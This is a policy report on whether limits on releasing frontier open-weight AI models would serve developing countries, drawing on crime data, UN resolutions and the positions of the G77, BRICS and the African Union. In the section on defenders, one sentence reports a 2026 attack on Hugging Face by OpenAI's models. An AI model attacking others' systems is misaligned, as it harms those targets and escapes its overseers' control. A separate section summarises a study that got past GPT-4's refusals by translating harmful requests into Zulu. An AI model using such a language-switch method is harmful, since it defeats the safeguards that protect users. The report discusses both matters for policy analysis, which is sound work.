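INTERPOL reports that losses from cybercrime in Africa rose from $192 million to $484 million between 2024 and 2025, while the number of victims rose from 35,000 to 87,000. The increase may largely reflect bigger police operations, since the 2024 figures closely match those INTERPOL announced for a single operation that year, Serengeti. This is a simpler explanation than criminals using AI to reach more people, though that would also fit the steady average loss of about $5,500 per victim. The totals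 are very uncertain, as INTERPOL also estimates at least $5 billion in direct damage for 2025, ten times the reported losses.

Better local-language models could make fraud worse. Many of the scams INTERPOL describes use French or English, which models already write well. A model that explains medicines clearly in Hausa could also help a scammer write a convincing Hausa message posing as a relative who needs money. This danger would come from small, adapted models, which a limit on frontier models is meant to leave unrestricted.

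### Sexual deepfakes

In sextortion, an offender threatens to publish intimate images unless the victim pays. The security company TrendAI recorded 600,000 sextortion detections in Africa in 2025, but most came from mass emails sent by a network of hijacked computers. The senders may have no images at all, so the figure is poor evidence about deepfakes. More direct evidence comes from Ghana, where INTERPOL reports that losses among victims aged 18 to 24 rose fivefold in 2025, largely because offenders made fake sexual images from photos on social media. Bengio and colleagues find that such abuse is well documented worldwide but that systematic data on its prevalence and severity remain limited.

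INTERPOL does not name the software the offenders in Ghana used. Open-weight image models could produce such pictures, and they have been public since Stability AI released Stable Diffusion in 2022. Training that model took about 150,000 chip-hours on Nvidia A100s. Even if the chips had run at full speed, the total would be less than 2% of the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. A release authority for frontier models would therefore have had no reason to review Stable Diffusion, and it could not recall the copies now in circulation.

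Realistic fake video will probably become cheaper to make, and victims in conservative societies may face severe consequences even when people suspect an image is fake. The measures most likely to help are laws against making the images, quick removal by social media companies, and police who can investigate. INTERPOL finds that most African police agencies have no specialised unit for digital sexual abuse.

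### Political deception

There is less evidence of political deception with AI in developing countries. Hackers took over government-linked social media accounts in Tanzania before the 2025 election and spread disinformation, but INTERPOL mentions no AI in that case. It also reports deepfake videos of African national leaders, but scammers used these to sell fake trading platforms. Repeated fakes of a president could still make voters doubt genuine recordings.

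Bengio and colleagues report that, in experiments, AI-generated content can influence people as effectively as human writing. Such experiments cannot establish that AI has changed an election, because voters also hear from parties, relatives and the press. Future models may be more persuasive, especially in long individual conversations. If persuasiveness depends heavily on a model's general ability, a limit on frontier models could slow the spread of more persuasive AI. But today's models are already good enough to produce fake videos and large numbers of short posts.

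### Biological misuse

Nobody has publicly documented a biological attack that relied on AI, in developing countries or elsewhere. But Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Such safeguards offer little protection once a model's weights are public.

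It is unclear how close open-weight models are to the same level. AISI's estimate of four to seven months applies only to cyber tasks, and AISI says its results cannot be used to infer other abilities. A would-be attacker also needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill, which no model supplies.

Developing countries have a strong interest in preventing such an attack wherever it starts, because a contagious disease would spread across borders. The 2014–2016 Ebola epidemic, a natural outbreak, killed more than 11,000 people, almost all of them in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone. Outbreaks in countries with strong health systems ended quickly. According to a Brookings essay on open access to AI in Africa, the continent is ill-equipped to enforce safeguards against biological and similar threats. A government in that position cannot protect itself by regulating its own developers, so it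 would depend on other states to stop dangerous releases.

### Are safeguards weaker in local languages?

The Brookings essay points out that developers test multilingual models mostly in English, so dangerous behaviour in other languages may go unnoticed. A 2023 study provides some direct evidence of this. Researchers at Brown University translated harmful requests into several languages and sent them to GPT-4, which was OpenAI's strongest model at the time. The model gave harmful answers to less than 1% of the requests in English, but to about half of them in Zulu.

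OpenAI has replaced GPT-4, and newer models may refuse more consistently. GPT-4 was also closed, so its poor safeguards in Zulu are not an argument against open weights in particular. But OpenAI could correct a closed model for all its users at once, while the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a better version and hope that people install it.

The language gap in safeguards matters little to determined criminals, who can translate their prompts or remove the safeguards. Ordinary users have more at stake. A teenager who asks a chatbot about self-harm in Zulu may get an answer it would withhold in English. Limits on releasing frontier models would not fix this, but testers who speak the language could help.

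### Defenders need models too

Open weights can also help people respond to attacks. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face used open-weight models to help defend itself against the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's models. Police and hospitals could also want such models, because an investigator may be unable to send intimate images of a victim, or logs containing patients' details, to a foreign company. A closed model might also refuse to examine malicious code that the investigator needs to understand. In INTERPOL's survey, 33% of agencies already used AI to detect threats and 31% used it for work such as digital forensics.

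Defenders still need people who can act on what a model finds. Among the agencies surveyed, 92% named a lack of technical expertise as the main barrier to adopting AI tools. A hospital has to keep its services running while it fixes every flaw an attacker might find, and the attacker needs to find only one. If both get a new open-weight model on the same day, the attacker can probably use it sooner. For poorly defended countries, this likely head start is a better argument for restriction than the existing crime figures.

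The Brookings essay makes a longer-term argument that open access lets African researchers examine models, train them to behave more safely and test them in African languages. However, its definition of open access includes APIs and staged releases, so much of its case would still hold under limits on publishing weights. One advantage of published weights is that these researchers can use them without asking anyone's permission. Sienka Dounia, an African safety researcher interviewed for the essay, said he met scepticism when he asked developers for access to models.

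The essay also acknowledges that open access achieves little without hardware. In a study of data scientists on Zindi, an African platform for AI competitions, only 1% had GPUs on-site and 4% paid for them in the cloud. The other 95% used ordinary laptops or free online tools with tight limits. Few of them could do much with a model of Kimi K3's size. They would lose more from restrictions that covered small models or removed the large models that others distil into small ones.

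### Which harms could a frontier release limit reduce?

| Harm | What an offender needs | Likely effect of a frontier limit |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on known flaws | Existing tools and models | Very little |
| Automated attacks with newly developed exploits | A model near today's closed frontier | Could delay them, if other suppliers also hold back |
| Fraud | A competent small model or a closed chatbot | Very little |
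| Sexual deepfakes | An image model that is already public | None |
| Political deception | Existing text, voice and video models | Little, unless stronger models persuade much better |
| Biological attack | Expert guidance, plus materials and laboratory skill | Potentially large, but the size of the risk is unknown |

The limit would help most against harms that are still mainly projected. These harms deserve attention now because a government cannot withdraw a model's weights after they have contributed to a biological attack. But a health minister should not expect an international authority to reduce the fraud and ransomware the country already faces.

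A limit could reduce the projected harms only if it covered every producer of comparable models and companies also policed their APIs for misuse. To reduce harm from cyberattacks, a delay would also have to give poorly defended offices time to improve their security. Six months would be enough for a hospital to update its software, back up its records and practise working without its computers, if someone paid for the staff. Woodward and Rogoyski find that the AI-run attacks seen so far relied on familiar weaknesses such as unpatched systems and default passwords. Fixing those would protect the hospital against attackers using any model, including those already published.

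## What have UN resolutions and meetings said about openness and access?

Between March 2024 and August 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted four texts that deal with open-source AI or open models. Every member state has a vote in the Assembly, so the texts are good evidence of what governments worldwide could agree on. The texts supported open models, usually with a reference to risks or safety, but did not give any country a right to the weights of a frontier model.

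| Text | Who led the negotiations | Wording on open AI |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution 78/265, March 2024 | United States | Encourages research on the benefits and risks of AI for development, including open-source AI |
| Resolution 78/311, July 2024 | China | Notes the "positive benefits" of open models "as well as the potential risks" |
| Global Digital Compact, September 2024 | Sweden and Zambia | Commits governments to develop and share "safe and secure" open models |
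| Resolution 79/325, August 2025 | Costa Rica and Spain | Lists open models as a topic for discussion |

The Assembly adopted all four without a vote. No government objected strongly enough to force one, but a government can join a consensus while disliking much of the text. The Compact's adoption was the most contested, though the dispute had little to do with AI. The Compact is an annex to the Pact for the Future, a broad agreement on international cooperation. Russia tried at the last minute to amend the Pact to rule out UN interference in states' domestic affairs, and the Assembly voted 143 to 7, with 15 abstentions, not to consider the amendment.

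Assembly resolutions on such subjects are recommendations, so a producer state that ignored one would not break a treaty. Other governments could still quote the resolution in later negotiations, where diplomats often reuse agreed wording. Resolution 79/325 had more practical effect because the Assembly used it to create the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, under its power to set up UN bodies.

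### Benefits and risks in the same sentence

The United States led work on the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), which became resolution 78/265. The first draft listed 55 sponsors, including Brazil, Chile, Kenya and South Africa. The resolution had more than 120 sponsors by the time it was adopted, according to SC Media.

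The resolution mentions openness once, in the fifteenth item of a long list. There the Assembly encouraged research and cooperation to "understand, balance and address" the benefits and risks of AI in closing digital divides, including the "scaling up of digital solutions such as open-source artificial intelligence systems". The Assembly thus invited study of open-source AI without expressing a preference for or against it.

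The Assembly also encouraged measures to identify, test for and reduce risks "prior to the deployment and use" of AI systems. Supporters of a release authority could cite this passage, since developers lose control of an open-weight model once they publish it. But the Assembly did not say who should act on a bad test result, or whether anyone should be able to stop a release.

In July 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), numbered 78/311. It had more than 140 sponsors and US support, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. This time the Assembly mentioned open models by name and was slightly more favorable to openness. It noted the "positive benefits of open-source software, open models and open data" in spreading the gains from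 AI, along with the potential risks. It also asked governments to consider both when expanding the "responsible use" of open-source AI.

None of the three resolutions defines an open model or mentions weights. Open source usually means more than published weights, so a government could argue that the American-led text does not cover models such as Llama and Qwen. The phrase "open models" in the Chinese-led text is broad enough to include them.

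Opponents of a release limit would find their strongest support in the Chinese-led resolution. In it, the General Assembly emphasised that states "should enjoy equal opportunities" in designing, developing and using AI, and called for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment". China probably had American restrictions in mind. After the adoption, its ambassador criticised a US proposal to restrict American investment in Chinese AI, ABC News reported.

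Neither the United States nor China seems to have treated its own resolution as a limit on its export policy. Two years after the United States led a call for equitable access to the benefits of AI, Lutnick's order cut foreigners off from Anthropic's two newest models. China has since drafted licence requirements for its largest models.

### Access to what?

In both 2024 resolutions, the General Assembly gave no one a duty to supply the weights of a closed model, so it created no right to them. It supported technology transfer "on mutually agreed terms", a standard UN phrase which means that the owner has to consent. If a health ministry asked Anthropic for the weights of Fable 5, the company could refuse without contradicting either resolution. In resolution 78/311, the Assembly also tied equal opportunities to respect for intellectual property.

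The wording on access is just as loose. In resolution 78/265, the UN General Assembly called for "inclusive and equitable access to the benefits" of digital transformation and trustworthy AI. In resolution 79/325, it wanted to "facilitate access to artificial intelligence applications". A ministry that uses a chatbot through an API has access to an application and to some of its benefits, so a producer state could claim to honour both passages by offering API access alone.

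The UN texts give much more space to capacity building than to openness. In resolution 78/311, the UN General Assembly encouraged training, technical assistance, joint research laboratories and AI centres in developing countries, along with more financing, partly through "voluntary cooperative initiatives". In resolution 78/265, it called for "urgently mobilizing" technology transfer, technical assistance and finance. Neither resolution sets an amount or a deadline for donors. In the Global Digital Compact, governments asked the Secretary-General for options for voluntary funding, taking into account an earlier proposal for a Global Fund on AI.

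### The Compact's conditional commitment

Of the four texts, the Global Digital Compact contains the strongest support for openness. Governments committed to develop, share and maintain "safe and secure" open-source software, open data and open AI models. They also counted open models as digital public goods, provided the models comply with privacy and other applicable law and "do no harm".

That last condition would exclude almost every useful language model if read literally, because most general-purpose models can also help a scammer. A loose reading would exclude hardly any, and governments did not say who should decide how to read it.

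The Digital Public Goods Alliance (2026), which promotes these technologies, believes that the Compact recognises them as "the backbone of an equitable digital future". But a government could keep its commitment under the Compact by funding a small open Yoruba-language model while opposing the release of a frontier model's weights. Governments also agreed in the Compact "to identify and mitigate risks and to ensure human oversight of technology".

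A year later, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), resolution 79/325, did not repeat the commitment to open models. It listed "the development of open-source software, open data and open artificial intelligence models" only as the last of seven topics for the Global Dialogue, the first being safe, secure and trustworthy AI. The Assembly did not mention the risks of open models this time.

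All three resolutions exclude military AI. This could matter a great deal because much of the case for limiting releases concerns weapons and attacks on infrastructure. A producer state might argue that an agreement on these dangers is a security matter and so falls outside the resolutions. Developing countries could answer that the same weights can run an AI assistant for nurses, so a rule against publishing them would affect civilian ministries even if its purpose was security.

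### The first Global Dialogue

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, including over 60 ministers. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, describe it as the first international AI forum to bring together all 193 UN members. However, the UN's own page, *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, reports delegations from 163 countries, so about 30 members appear not to have attended.

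Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes how countries that depend on foreign technology face a difficult choice between proprietary American systems and open-weight Chinese models. The Dialogue's programme made it harder to discuss that choice as a whole, because the United Nations placed open models and capacity building under a theme on closing AI divides and safety under a separate theme. A minister could praise open models in one session and demand stronger safeguards in another without explaining how to reconcile the two.

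According to Tanner and colleagues, Secretary-General António Guterres called for "locked-in access" for developing countries. The phrase could mean published weights, a guaranteed API or shared computing power. The United States took part only at working level, and its speaker, a White House adviser, emphasised adoption and economic growth. The European Commission's representative asked for an independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom.

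#### What the Co-Chairs concluded

El Salvador's and Estonia's ambassadors to the UN chaired the meeting and wrote its summary. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, from the UN's office for digital technologies, sets out the four areas where they saw views converging:

- AI has great promise if governments weigh its opportunities against its risks and build "capacity, not access alone".
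- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions persist, so countries need investment, cooperation and "access to relevant technologies and resources".
- Governments and companies must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout the life of an AI system.
- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

Open models do not appear in any of the four points. "Relevant technologies" could include them, but it could equally refer to chips or an API. The omission is weak evidence about governments' opinions, since chairs may leave out a subject because participants disagreed about it or because few people raised it. The first point helps neither side of the argument over release, because if access alone is not enough, neither publishing weights nor providing API accounts will close the divide.

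The summary is also the Co-Chairs' account, so it does not commit the governments that attended. Tanner and colleagues discussed the meeting with officials and experts later in July. Several thought it had gone fairly well, and more than one saw it as the first real opportunity for governments of the Global South to shape AI governance. Others found the discussion too abstract.

### What the consultation rankings can show

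The organisers consulted for six months beforehand and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity building first, while most other groups put safety first. Because of how the organisers collected the answers, these rankings do not show that developing countries want technology and that campaigners in rich countries want limits.

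The OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly wealthy states, reproduced the question in its reply. Respondents could select up to four themes from resolution 79/325 that reflected their "priorities for urgent action and active engagement", and did not have to put them in order. The published rankings therefore probably show how many respondents in each group selected each theme.

If 50 governments answered, and 45 selected capacity building while 44 selected safety, capacity building would rank first even if every government that selected safety considered it more important. Two groups can also end up with opposite rankings even when almost all their members selected both themes.

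The government category includes rich and poor countries, and the other groups were not particularly Western. More than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, and civil society sent the largest share, according to the Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Many of the organisations that chose safety were therefore probably from developing countries. All of them volunteered to take part, so their answers cannot be taken to represent public opinion anywhere.

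The question was also about what respondents wanted to work on, so selecting capacity building does not mean that a respondent opposed release limits. A health ministry with two engineers might select it because it needs help, and leave the safety of frontier models to governments that can test them.

One box covered open models, open-source software and open data together, so a government might have selected it to get better weather data. The safety box was equally broad. A respondent worried about chatbots giving wrong medical advice would have chosen the same box as one who wanted to stop the publication of dangerous weights. Even a full table of the results would therefore not show what governments think about limiting the release of model weights.

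### The Scientific Panel on open weights

The Scientific Panel discussed open weights much more directly in the preliminary report it presented in Geneva. The panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity, and the report is not an official position of the UN or any government. The Assembly also told the panel not to prescribe policy. According to Tanner and colleagues, the panel's co-chairs declined to make recommendations, saying these would politicise its work.

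The panel says open-weight models have a "sovereignty advantage" in data control and continuity, but finds that their developers can do almost nothing to reduce misuse. It rates closed-model developers' control over misuse much higher, but still considers it "currently insufficient".

The panel considers the resulting safety gap more serious as open-weight models approach capabilities that could threaten national infrastructure. According to the United Nations report, closing that gap is necessary for enjoying the benefits of open weights. The report neither proposes nor rules out stopping releases to close it.

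The panel judges that national security considerations "will likely restrict access to the most powerful models". It points to wider access to computing power, support for regional development and investment in more languages as ways to make countries that lag behind less dependent. These measures would also reduce the pressure a supplier could exert by threatening to withdraw computing power. For local developers, the panel suggests cheaper or easier API access and computing credits, alongside downloadable weights.

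This resembles the outline of a bargain in which developing countries accept limits on frontier models in exchange for other help. But the panel predicted the restrictions without endorsing them, and no state has offered the help in return. The panel also warned that the Global South is especially vulnerable to misuse, so it did not treat openness as developing countries' only interest.

### Would a narrow release limit conflict with these texts?

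A limit covering only models that had failed tests for dangerous capabilities would not contradict any of the four texts. In them, governments encouraged testing before deployment, mentioned the risks of open models and made technology transfer subject to the owner's consent. The Compact's commitment to share open models comes closest to conflicting with such a limit, but it covers "safe and secure" models, and a model that had failed those tests would be very unlikely to qualify.

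A broader limit would be harder to defend. If it covered the next base model for SEA-LION or N-ATLaS, governments could say that it broke the Compact's commitment. They could also quote resolution 78/265, in which the UN General Assembly said that standards for trustworthy AI should "promote, not hinder" equitable access to AI's benefits.

A rule would go against the language on equal opportunities and non-discrimination in resolution 78/311 if it let American and Chinese companies publish models but stopped an Indian company from publishing comparable ones. A rule that applied equally to every company could still favour some of them, since a developer that sells only API access loses nothing when an authority refuses permission to release a model's weights. The resolutions are too vague to settle whether that would count as discrimination.

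How states reached the agreement would also matter. In both 2024 resolutions, the Assembly supported developing countries' "effective, equitable and meaningful participation" in discussions of AI governance. Even a narrow limit would be hard to reconcile with that position if the United States and China negotiated it alone. The UN panel cites a count by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, that 118 countries take no part in the major discussions, most of them in the Global South.

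Governments have a chance to be more specific in 2027. The second Dialogue will meet in New York on 3 and 4 May, co-chaired by the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea. Under resolution 79/325, the Co-Chairs must consult governments to agree "common understandings on priority areas", which will feed into a review of the Compact. During that review, the Assembly may also decide whether to continue the Dialogue and the panel.

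Unlike the Geneva summary, the common understandings will need governments' agreement. A developing country that wanted to protect its access to small models, or to set conditions for accepting limits, could try to have those terms included. If governments only repeat that open models have benefits and risks, a future release authority will still have no guidance on which models it may withhold or what it owes the countries that wanted them.

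## What do the G77, BRICS and the African Union want?

The main groups of developing countries want money, training, technology and a real say in AI governance. None is known to have taken a position on limiting the release of model weights. BRICS leaders have encouraged open models, while the G77 did not mention them in its main statements on AI governance in January and July 2026.

The G77 has 134 members. BRICS is a group of eleven emerging economies, including Brazil, Russia, India, China, South Africa, Indonesia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The African Union (AU) has 55 member states. The memberships overlap, and Ethiopia belongs to all three.

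The table compares recent statements from the Group of 77, the South Centre and BRICS leaders. The Group of 77 (2026) set out its views in New York in January, and Uruguay spoke for it at the Global Dialogue in Geneva in July. *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) is from the South Centre, a research organisation in Geneva. Developing countries founded the centre, but its statements do not commit their governments. BRICS leaders adopted a statement on AI governance in July 2025 and a broader declaration in September 2026.

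| Subject | G77 and China | South Centre | BRICS leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open models | No mention | Promote open-source AI | Encourage open-source development and open models, subject to national policy |
| Technology transfer | Wants more, especially from developed countries | Wants to make it mandatory | Want more, balanced against intellectual property |
| Unilateral controls | No mention | No mention | Object to unilateral trade barriers in general |
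| Safety | Supports it, with help for countries to implement it | Wants developing countries to help design safety tests | Want action against misuse and prudence about the most advanced AI |
| The UN's role | The most legitimate forum | Should anchor the discussions | At the core of AI governance |

### The G77's silence on open models

In July the Group of 77 (2026) called AI a development issue above all and proposed four priorities: permanent capacity building, voluntary finance, a Dialogue that leads to practical help, and better coordination within the UN. It came closest to discussing open weights when it predicted that the next divide would be about "access to the capacity to shape technology", including the capacity to adapt it to national needs. A health ministry with a model's weights and a few engineers has much more of that capacity than one with only an API account.

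The G77 did not go on to defend open weights, although it easily could have. The South Centre did so at the same meeting, arguing that open-source AI lets countries build for their own languages and avoid dependence on a single supplier. The G77 also welcomed the UN Scientific Panel's report and cited its findings on the concentration of computing power and models, but did not respond to the panel's prediction that national security concerns would restrict access to the most powerful models. The members may have disagreed about open weights, or the speech may have been too short to cover them.

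On safety, the G77 accepted that transparency, accountability and human oversight are essential, but said these principles "must be accompanied by concrete support". It could make the same demand in negotiations over release limits, but so far it has attached the condition only to principles that every country would apply at home. Under release limits, producer states would do most of the work of keeping frontier weights private, so a country without frontier developers would need support mainly to make up for what it lost.

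The two organisations have firmer views on who should decide. The G77 calls the UN the most legitimate and inclusive forum, and in January it asked for the Dialogue to keep a "strong intergovernmental foundation", which a release authority run by AI companies would lack. The South Centre wants developing countries to help design safety approaches and evaluation frameworks, which would include the tests an authority used to refuse a model.

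The South Centre would also make technology transfer mandatory, a much stronger demand than the "mutually agreed terms" in the UN resolutions. It prefers compatible national rules over uniform ones, so that each country can respond to local conditions. A single worldwide release threshold would be hard to reconcile with that preference. Different national thresholds would fit it better, but a developer could then publish a model wherever the rules were weakest.

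### How far BRICS leaders went

In the July 2025 statement, BRICS leaders encouraged open-source development "in line with national policies and priorities", so a member could restrict its own developers without breaking the agreement. This wording is more cautious than *BRICS calls for open source for technology in a statement on AI* (Cardoso, 2025), in which Brazil's public news agency reported that the group was advocating open-source AI and the global sharing of technology.

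The leaders also encouraged "resource-efficient, specialized, and open foundational models". N-ATLaS and SEA-LION fit that description much better than Kimi K3 does, and they would probably fall outside a frontier limit at first.

The leaders also wanted developers to design AI systems in ways that allow "effective detection and prevention of misuse", such as fraud and cyberattacks. This is harder to reconcile with open weights, because the developer of an open-weight model cannot detect such misuse once others hold copies. The leaders did not explain which aim should take priority when the two conflict.

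They were similarly divided on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that can match people at most intellectual work. They called for prudence, but also warned that AGI in the hands of a few actors could worsen inequality and create new forms of dependence. Supporters of restricting such a system's weights could cite the call for prudence, while opponents could argue that the restriction would leave the system in the hands of those few actors.

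At their 2026 summit in New Delhi, BRICS leaders committed to implementing the earlier statement, according to Mint's *BRICS leaders call for wider AI access, stronger global cooperation* (2026). They also called for more accessible AI resources, with safeguards for safety and reliability, and for a "sovereign and self-reliant digital ecosystem". AI resources could mean weights, chips, data or API accounts.

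Hindustan Times' *Terror, tariffs and AI* (2026) reports that the leaders expressed serious concern about unilateral tariffs and other trade barriers, which they considered contrary to World Trade Organization rules. Requiring a licence to export model weights might count as such a barrier. But the leaders were complaining about trade in general, and Lutnick's order on Anthropic's models and China's draft licences are both justified at least partly as security measures.

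BRICS governments support some international rules on technology. *Brics nations support open, safe and interoperable ICT ecosystem* (Aulakh, 2026) reports that they called for common global rules on supply chain security for digital products and encouraged states to consider ratifying the UN Convention against Cybercrime. The treaty requires governments to punish certain acts and help each other investigate them. It does not stop anyone from publishing a technology, so support for it is only weak evidence that BRICS members would accept a release authority. That support does suggest that they prefer rules negotiated at the UN, where all of them have a seat.

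They would care about who ran an authority as well as who created it. In the text reproduced as *BRICS Declaration 2026* (2026), BRICS leaders asked for more people from developing countries in senior posts at international organisations.

### The African Union's plan for Africa

The African Union's main AI policy is its *Continental AI Strategy* (2024), which its Executive Council adopted in Accra in July 2024. UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, gave technical support. The OECD's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) summarises the AU strategy's aims as increasing the benefits of AI, building capabilities, reducing risks, attracting investment and encouraging cooperation, and gives its implementation period as 2025 to 2030.

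The AU's AI strategy is mainly a plan for African institutions and governments rather than a list of demands on producer states. Akana and King'ori, in *The African Union's Continental AI Strategy*, expect it to guide countries as they write national AI rules. A health ministry could use it to argue for money to collect medical texts in local languages. But the AU adopted it more than two years before China drafted licences for its largest open-weight models, so it is a poor guide to what African governments would say about such licences.

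African governments' later initiatives have also emphasised investment. At a summit in Kigali in April 2025, many endorsed an Africa Declaration on AI that included plans for a $60 billion fund. The AU's priorities are therefore well documented, but anyone proposing a frontier limit would have to ask its members what they think of it.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has set up a new institution outside the UN, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Representatives of 29 countries, including Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Russia, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) also lists Brazil, Cuba, Serbia and Venezuela, and counts ten African and twelve Asian founding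 members.

Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). That brought the number of African signatories to 13, just under a quarter of the AU's membership.

WAICO's mandate is to promote international cooperation and global governance on AI, and to keep its development beneficial, safe and fair. China's foreign ministry calls WAICO an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. The ministry's account includes no voting rules, powers over companies or policy on open models.

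If the organisation gave each member one vote, developing countries would have a large majority. If it required consensus, any member could block a decision, including China and small countries such as Togo. China would probably have extra influence in either case as the host and the country that proposed the organisation.

WAICO could not currently impose a worldwide limit on releases, because the United States is not a member. It could still affect access to Chinese models. Homeland Security Newswire points out that an institution able to spread these models could also ration them. China has promised easier exports for capacity building among members, which gives countries a practical reason to join.

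Decisions to join the organisation also indicate how strongly BRICS governments feel about the UN's central role. In 2025 their leaders wanted to avoid fragmented and duplicated AI governance "at all costs". By the end of July 2026, at least five members (Brazil, China, Indonesia, Iran and Russia) had signed up to the organisation, which is outside the UN. They can reply that the 2025 statement accepted complementary regional frameworks, and that Secretary-General Guterres attended the signing. Even so, a government that calls the UN the proper forum may join another one if it offers something useful. Such governments could also join a release authority outside the UN.

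### Xi's offer to BRICS

Xi Jinping made a more specific offer on open models at the BRICS summit on 13 September. China would lead the creation of an "open-source zone" for AI in BRICS countries, according to The Standard's *China's Xi proposes BRICS 'open-source AI zone'*. It would help members develop and use large language models, and would organise research and training. He also proposed a shared cloud platform for training people, exchanging technology and coordinating industry, according to ABP Live's *China's Open-Source AI Push Meets India's Call For Inclusive Technology At BRICS*.

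The Indian Express' *China wants to create a BRICS open-source AI ecosystem* notes that the summit documents leave open which models members would use, where any shared cloud would be, how it would handle data and which countries would take part. These gaps make the offer hard to assess. A health ministry in Ethiopia can already download Qwen without joining anything. It would gain more from computing power, engineers or a binding promise that Alibaba's next models would be available too.

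In July Xi announced that China would offer developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminars over five years. Spread evenly across the G77, that would be about seven people per country each year. This could help a ministry with two engineers a lot, but it would not give a country its own AI industry.

The other BRICS leaders did not include Xi's proposal in the summit declaration. ETV Bharat's *Xi Jinping Pushes Open Source AI Plan At BRICS Summit In Delhi* (2026) takes this as a sign that some members, including India and the UAE, have not fully embraced China's vision. That may be right, but the leaders adopted the declaration on 12 September, the day before Xi's speech, and China may not have asked them to mention the proposal.

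On the other hand, diplomats usually negotiate such declarations for weeks. The leaders also "noted" several unfinished proposals, including a shared collection of digital tools for public services, so they could have mentioned Xi's plan in the same way without endorsing it. Its omission is therefore mild evidence of reluctance. No member is known to have formally accepted or rejected the offer, and China can bring it back when it chairs BRICS in 2027.

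### Four governments with different stakes

#### India

India wants wider access to AI models, but it also has its own developers. The Indian Express reports that the IndiaAI Mission subsidises computing power and supports Indian foundation models and datasets. A release authority might delay those models, and a Chinese-led programme might compete with them.

In February 2026 India hosted the AI Impact Summit, which ended with a New Delhi declaration separate from the BRICS one. Open source had been treated mainly as a security risk at the first such summit in 2023, but in Delhi it became central to debates on sovereignty and development, according to Computer Weekly's *India AI Impact Summit*. India also pushed for a framework for global AI governance. That push and Vaishnaw's phrase "responsible openness" suggest that India might discuss international rules on release, as long as it helped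 write them.

India has worked with France on an alternative to relying on American or Chinese technology. A Hindustan Times editorial describes their framework as based on strategic autonomy and democratic values, with open-access infrastructure and ways to share data while protecting privacy. The newspaper prefers this to Xi's plan because China requires models under its jurisdiction to serve state objectives, and because it is unclear what would happen to users' data.

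The concern about data applies much more to a shared cloud than to weights on a hospital's own servers. Qwen might still avoid subjects that are politically sensitive in China when an Indian hospital runs it, though the hospital's engineers could test for this and retrain the model. The editorial is a newspaper's opinion, so it does not show that the Indian government has rejected the offer.

#### Brazil

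Brazil seems more comfortable working with China. It hosted the 2025 BRICS summit, where President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva said AI must not be "a privilege for the few" (D'Auria, *Artificial intelligence must not be a privilege for the few*). A year later, Brazil became a founding member of WAICO.

Neither step shows whether Brazil would oppose a release limit. Lula's remark could support publishing weights, but it could also support an international authority that took decisions away from a few companies. The BRICS statement agreed in Rio places the UN at the centre of AI governance, so Brazil would probably look first at whether such an authority answered to the UN.

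#### The United Arab Emirates

The UAE belongs to the G77, though it is much richer than most developing countries. It publishes open-weight models and also benefits from those of other countries. The Technology Innovation Institute, a state-funded laboratory in Abu Dhabi, has published the Falcon series of open-weight models since 2023, and a university in the same city built its K2 Think model on Alibaba's Qwen2.5.

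The UAE accepted limits on cooperation with China in return for an AI partnership with the United States. This is the clearest case among the four of a government giving up some freedom in exchange for technology. The UAE might accept a limit on the release of frontier open-weight models for the same reason, if the offer included enough chips. Washington might not make such an offer to a country it considered a less valuable partner.

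#### Togo

Togo is one of the least developed countries, the UN's category for the poorest and most vulnerable states. Its minister for digital transformation, Cina Lawson, signed the WAICO agreement in person. No Togolese company is close to building a frontier model, so a frontier authority would have little reason to review a company there.

Togo could still lose access to future base models that others would have published. It might think training, servers and reliable electricity are worth the loss, or it might worry that the help would stop after a few years while the limit remained. Joining WAICO suggests that Togo is interested in Chinese help, but does not prevent it from accepting American help.

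### China as partner and supplier

The G77 lists China as a member, but China regards itself as a partner that supports the group, which is why their joint statements come from "the Group of 77 and China". China is also a founding member of BRICS and a major partner of the AU. Unlike almost every other country in these groups, it is a producer state and can decide which models the others receive.

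In January the G77 asked for technology transfer "in particular from developed to developing countries". China calls itself a developing country, so the G77 is mainly asking the United States, Europe and other rich states. It is asking little of China, whose companies publish most of the capable open-weight models.

China also criticises other countries' restrictions while preparing its own. Its minister of state security, Chen Yixin, accused unnamed countries of disrupting the AI supply chain with blacklists and closed technology systems, according to ETV Bharat. On 16 October, less than five weeks after Xi promised BRICS an open-source zone, Chinese ministries published their draft export controls.

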